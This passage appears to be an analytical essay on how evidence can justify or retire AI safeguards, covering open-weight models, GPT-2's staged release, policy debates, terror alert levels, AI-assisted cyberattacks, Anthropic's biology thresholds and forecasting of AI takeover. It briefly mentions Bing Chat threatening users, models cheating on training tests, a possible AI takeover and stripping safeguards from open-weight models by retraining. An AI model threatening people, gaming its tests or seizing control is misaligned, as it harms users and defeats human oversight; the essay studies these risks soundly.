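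### Models that anyone can download

The bank could compare accounts under the 15-character rule with old accounts that never had it. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those old accounts is *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can remove the safeguards from these models with a little further training, and the developer can't take the models back. If capable models without safeguards circulate for years and nobody causes a catastrophe with them, that should count against the claim that such models need safeguards.

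In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that "this absence should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". This is slightly too strong, because by Bayes' rule the absence is evidence of safety, though very weak evidence. Suppose that, if safeguards are needed, each year with capable, unguarded models in circulation brings a 2% chance of catastrophe. Two years without a catastrophe would then lower the probability that safeguards are needed from 50% to 49%.

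Even that assumes the unguarded models were capable enough to be dangerous. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. With that lag, an open-weight model would match Claude Opus 4 between October 2025 and March 2027. Until then, the lack of recorded incidents is mostly evidence about models that Anthropic would have released without ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

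Misuse is also harder to see. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor what people ask it, but nobody can monitor a model on a stranger's machine. Licences forbid some uses, but developers can do little to enforce them. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. People would notice a catastrophe, but they might not notice failed attempts or an attack that has been in preparation for years.

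People can start to learn whether a guarded model needs its safeguards once an unguarded model matches it. But by then an attacker can use the unguarded model instead, so the answer matters much less. The newest models, which people most want to know about, never have an unguarded equivalent to compare them with.

The bank's closed account showed that a short password could last as long as there was something to protect, but that example doesn't help much here either. A developer can retire a model that runs only on its own computers and delete the weights, but other people can keep their copies of an open-weight model, so nobody will ever be able to say that its chance of misuse has passed.

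OpenAI created its own comparison group when it released GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it announced the model, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August, and looked for signs of misuse. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then other researchers had built and published a model of the same size.

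Here a quiet period did help justify dropping a measure. It was fairly good evidence because spam is cheap and common. If the smaller versions had been very useful for spam, many spammers would probably have started using them within months, and somebody would have noticed. By contrast, OpenAI would have learned almost nothing from nine months without a biological attack. Its decision was also a bigger commitment than Anthropic's change to its classifiers, because Anthropic can reverse that change in a day, but OpenAI could never have recalled GPT-2.

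### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

Lawmakers face the same problem when they decide whether to require safeguards. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, and argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. That year the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate.

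*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quoted all of these and replied that too high a standard of evidence stops people from getting the evidence it requires. Companies hold much of that evidence and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have never happened before, so there is no record of them. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

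Casper and colleagues also pointed out that tobacco companies had called for more research to delay regulation, and that five of Bommasani's group had ties to AI companies that their article didn't disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the argument wrong. By 1965 researchers already had good evidence that smoking killed people, and the tobacco industry denied it. The tobacco case is therefore a reason to distrust an industry's doubts, but it doesn't show that governments should act before there is evidence. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a better example because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

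Their most useful point is the distinction between *substantive* and *process* rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a model, for example by forbidding a release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess the risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accepted that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they thought it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those produce knowledge.

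A duty to report incidents avoids most of Herley's argument because it doesn't depend on the claim that a catastrophe will happen without it. The duty is justified if the information is worth the paperwork, and after a few years people can check whether anyone used the reports.

The critics' best reply is probably that process rules are measures too and can pile up like any others. Casper and colleagues proposed 15 regulatory goals and called the danger of some needless paperwork from registering models "practically negligible". One form is negligible, but rules that bother only a few employees are the ones that tend to outlast their usefulness. Casper and colleagues answered the complaint about burdens by noting that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily, which is less comforting for a small company. A legislature could meet the objection by giving each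 reporting duty an expiry date, so that somebody has to argue for keeping it.

The critics seem to have a stronger case on substantive rules. A rule that forbade releases whenever a catastrophe was merely possible would forbid nearly all of them. But if only observed harm counts as evidence, no safeguard against a new kind of catastrophe could be justified until after the first one. Evidence about what models can do offers a middle standard, and trials like the one by Hong and colleagues can supply it. The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Bommasani's group also wanted a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though without saying what regulators should do about them.

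A developer can also build a safeguard without switching it on. The trial organiser who wrote for METR argued that companies should build safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop. Anthropic similarly said that it activated ASL-3 early to practise before the protections were required. A classifier costs money to build, but it blocks no questions until the developer turns it on. The developer can decide in advance which trial result would lead it to do so.

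California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If a developer has to publish its thresholds, outsiders can hold it to them, even if they still can't observe whether a model would have been safe without its safeguards.

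## Claims about how large the threat from AI is

Disputes about safeguards are often about how likely an attack is. Governments and companies tend to answer with a *threat level*, a statement or label for how likely or severe attacks currently are. Someone who hears that the threat is "high" can ask what will happen if this is true that wouldn't happen if it were false. The best-known threat level of recent decades implied nothing specific of this kind.

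### Nine years of yellow and orange

In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the danger of terrorism: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level*, officials changed the level 17 times in eight years but never lowered it to green or blue. They raised it to red once, in August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

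On the US terror alert scale, yellow meant a "significant risk of terrorist attacks". A year without an attack wouldn't contradict this, because a significant risk doesn't always lead to an attack. An attack wouldn't have contradicted green either, because a low risk isn't zero. So no event could show that officials had picked the wrong colour. The scale also covered both the probability of an attack and its gravity, as Defense Media Network's *A New Code* points out, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely huge one.

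Schneier argued in *Why Terror Alert Codes Never Made Sense* that lowering the level was politically impossible, because people would have blamed the Department of Homeland Security if an attack had come while it was blue or green. The bank's head of security has the same reason to keep his password rule. This incentive also makes the alert level nearly useless as evidence. If officials will announce at least yellow whether or not anyone is planning an attack, then by Bayes' rule the announcement shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the threat. A move from yellow to orange may have carried some information, but the constant warnings desensitised the public, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*.

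A threat label can still be useful as an instruction. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier contrasted the colours, which didn't require anyone to do anything specific, with the US military's DEFCON levels, which require units to take specific actions whenever the level changes.

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded terror alerts with two kinds of alert. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that an "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of a credible threat that is also specific and impending. The colour-coded alerts had no expiry dates or clear criteria, according to Truthdig's *Homeland Security to Retire Color Coded Terror Alert System*, whereas the new alerts expire.

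If the department issues an alert for June, anyone can record on 1 July whether an attack or a foiled plot followed. Herley's Claim 1 includes an exception for predictions with a time limit like this one. A single alert proves little, because a credible threat may not lead to an attack. But after 40 alerts, a researcher could compare those months with 40 months without alerts. If plots were equally common in both, the alerts would have given people no useful information. Nobody could run this comparison on the lower half of the colour scale, because officials never declared a green month.

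An end date also means somebody has to decide to continue the warning, though they may not think hard about it. In December 2015 the department added bulletins about general trends, and it often replaced an expiring bulletin with another.

### Cyberattacks, which people can count

Attacks on computers are common enough to count by the month, so people can compare claims about them with figures. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI was helping people find software flaws very quickly, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks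 since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Horne's warning gave a direction and a rough period, so events could have proved it wrong. But a marked rise could mean 20% or tenfold, and the agency that made the forecast was also judging the result. The dates are also hard to reconcile, since experts might have noticed the rise by early November if it began in September. But victims may have been slow to report attacks, or more attackers may have been using AI without many more succeeding.

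Japan has figures on leaks of personal data, which companies there must report within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, says that the privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from fewer than seven a day to about 52.

The number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports, because one attack on a company that stores data for others can produce many reports. On 13 November attackers broke into KARTE, a service run by the Japanese firm Plaid, and the breach affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If all of them filed reports, that attack alone produced more than the 2,094 reports the regulator received between 1 April and 16 October. Attacks do seem to have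 increased too. A research firm counted 52 breaches in November at providers of cloud services such as email distribution, which had suffered fewer than ten a month until the summer. The firm counted breaches at the providers themselves, so the figure probably isn't inflated by counting every customer.

It is harder to say how much of the increase is due to AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that people think AI helped with many of the breaches. Criminals starting to use AI tools could explain a jump in October, but so could one gang finding a flaw in a popular product. Investigators can do better by looking for traces of the tools. The NCSC named six, of which Artex was getting the most attention, and said that they were noisy and so easy to detect. Investigators will therefore overestimate AI's share of the breaches, since they will miss more of the quiet intruders who work by hand. If the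 makers of these tools learn to hide them, investigators will underestimate it instead.

Evidence that attackers used an AI tool also doesn't establish that the attack depended on it. According to Martin, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability they couldn't already get. AI instead gave them speed, persistence and low cost. The effect should then appear as more attacks of familiar kinds, so monthly counts are a sensible place to look for it, provided somebody records which tools the attackers used.

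The NCSC added that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This may well be true, but it is hard to refute as stated, because after any break-in an expert can find some good practice that the victim neglected. A testable version would name a specific practice, such as installing urgent updates within a week, and compare how many firms suffered break-ins with and without it. Victims' reports alone are not enough for this comparison, because they leave out firms that were careless but suffered no break-in.

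Researchers would have enough victims to study. Detecting a measure that halves the risk takes about 47 victims in the unprotected group, and Japan had 830 reports in 16 days. However, researchers would have to count all the customers of one hacked provider as a single attack. Those customers' own updates and passwords would have made no difference. They would have needed to choose a more careful provider or give it less data.

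### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

No mass-casualty biological attack is known to have been carried out with AI's help. By the 95% standard used for the bank, three years without one rule out only a yearly risk above 63%. AI developers therefore judge the threat mainly by what their models can do.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons and is much like the threshold behind its ASL-3 decision in 2025. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

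On 9 November 2026 the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone else. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used Mythos to plan projects involving either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Of 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated the originality of its ideas.

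Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new AI models in detail, agreed with the verdict and asked what higher number would have changed it. He expected some later model to bring a sudden jump, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

He is in effect asking for a stated condition. Anthropic's policy says that the company can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is partly excusable, because many biology tests have become too easy for models within a year or two, and a pass mark fixed in 2024 might now mean nothing. But without a pass mark, the company decides what score is high enough after it has seen the result. In June 2026 Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and in September it held the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some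 uncertainty". It also revised the threshold for new weapons that year, as the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) shows, so verdicts from different months may not be based on quite the same threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 comes close to what Mowshowitz wanted when it says that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that, in the company's view, kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. If Anthropic listed those weaknesses and promised to treat CB-2 as crossed once a model no longer had them, outsiders could check the next verdict against the list.

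There are good grounds for his worry about sudden jumps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how far a test can understate a model's ability. In one hacking test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that dangerous abilities could appear at the same time as the milder ones that developers hope will serve as a warning.

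Frequent model releases make claims about the size of the threat from AI harder to check, because some of the tests take a lot of human work. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the determination depended heavily on such tests.

### What could show that a safety level is wrong

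Labels such as CB-1 and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are *ordinal*. They rank models without measuring how far apart they are, so a model one level up might be slightly more dangerous or a thousand times more dangerous. The bank couldn't use such a label in its break-even calculation, which requires a probability.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treated the safety levels in Anthropic's first policy as a way of measuring the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe, from things people can observe, such as test results. She asked whether such a measure is reliable, meaning that different assessors reach the same level, and valid, meaning that the level reflects the actual risk. A developer could check reliability now by giving the same evidence to several independent panels. Validity is much harder to check, because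 there are no catastrophes to compare the levels with.

Somebody can show that a level is too low by getting the model to do what its developer thought it couldn't, but no demonstration can show that a level is too high, since a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the model badly. Errors on the side of caution therefore tend to survive, as they do in Herley's ratchet. In biology the best available demonstration is a trial with harmless materials, like the one with 153 novices. If models at a higher level don't help people more in such trials than models at a lower one, the levels are probably in the wrong order.

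Safety levels resemble DEFCON more than they resemble the colours, because crossing a threshold commits the developer to stronger safeguards, but this link has loosened. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 while judging that only CB-1 had been met. The added protections make a mistaken verdict less dangerous, but the verdict no longer explains which safeguards the company uses. The post proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model removes. More levels would at least give people more chances to discover that an assessment was wrong.

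### Warnings with a date

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Because he set a time limit, people can check in November 2029 whether a takeover happened, which they couldn't do if he had said only that AI will take over some day.

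Setting a date doesn't make a prediction testable if the predicted event is vague. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform attack and defence in computing within months. By December, two people could disagree about whether it had. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. That is clearer, but someone would still have to decide how much an attack must rely on AI to count as "AI-powered". A gradual AI takeover might also be hard to recognise, though a sudden one would be obvious.

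Christiano's warning also gives no number for "high". Suppose he meant 30%, while a sceptic says 1%. Three years without a takeover would have a probability of 70% on his view and 99% on hers. After those three years, someone who had initially thought both views equally credible should give his a probability of about 41%. The evidence would weaken his view but not refute it, since a 30% risk usually doesn't materialise.

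Many forecasts together are more informative. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower is better. When the true probability is q, the score to expect on average is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster who overstates or understates a danger can expect a worse score than one who gives the true probability. The table compares a forecaster who always says 30% with one who always says 5%.

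| | Average score for 30% | Average score for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question, and the event doesn't happen | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| 20 questions, and 1 event happens | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 20 questions, and 6 events happen | 0.21 | 0.27 |

If the true probability is 30%, a forecaster who says 5% still has a 70% chance of scoring better on a single question than one who says 30%. Over 20 such questions, the forecaster who says 5% scores better only if three or fewer of the events happen, which has about an 11% chance.

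This calculation assumes that the events are independent, but the events in AI forecasts often aren't. One unexpected advance could make ten of them happen at once, and the 20 questions would then provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. A takeover forecast is also hard to score, because if a takeover happened there might be nobody left to score it. Christiano can therefore lose points on the forecast but probably never gain any. He and the sceptic would learn more by forecasting things that should happen earlier if he is right, such as how often new models cheat on the tests that developers use to train them. A good record on such questions would be better evidence that a forecaster is right about takeovers than a confident manner is, though it wouldn't be proof.

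### The claim that there is no serious threat

A single event could refute the claim that AI will never do serious harm. By Popper's standard, this makes it a better claim than the prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe some day, which no event could refute. But the event that refutes it may itself be a catastrophe. A bank can survive learning from a few thefts that its passwords are too short, but nobody would want to learn about the threat of engineered viruses from an outbreak.

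The claim is also easy to protect from counterevidence. After the Japanese breaches, a sceptic could say that nobody had proved AI's part in them, that the attackers used old weaknesses, that the victims should have been more careful, and that nobody died. Each reply has some merit, and the first is correct on the published evidence. But if he has a reply to every incident, he is using "serious" to mean "worse than anything so far", and he is no longer predicting anything. The head of security protected his claim in the same way with the phrase "sufficiently motivated attacker".

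Someone who doubts that the threat is large can also make his claim falsifiable by saying beforehand what would change his mind. He could name, for example, a finding by investigators that attackers with little skill used AI to shut down a hospital for a week. On biology, he could name a result in a laboratory trial, as the forecasters who studied the novices did, so that he doesn't have to wait for an epidemic.

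People who fear the worst can make the opposite mistake and count every incident as evidence for their view. Thieves would use AI to steal customer records whether or not AI could ever take over the world, so such thefts are hardly evidence about whether it could.

A more careful sceptic says the risk is small rather than zero. She might put the chance of a catastrophe in the next three years at 0.1%, while her opponent says 10%. Three years without a catastrophe would barely shift the odds between their two estimates, but a single catastrophe would multiply the odds in her opponent's favour by 100.
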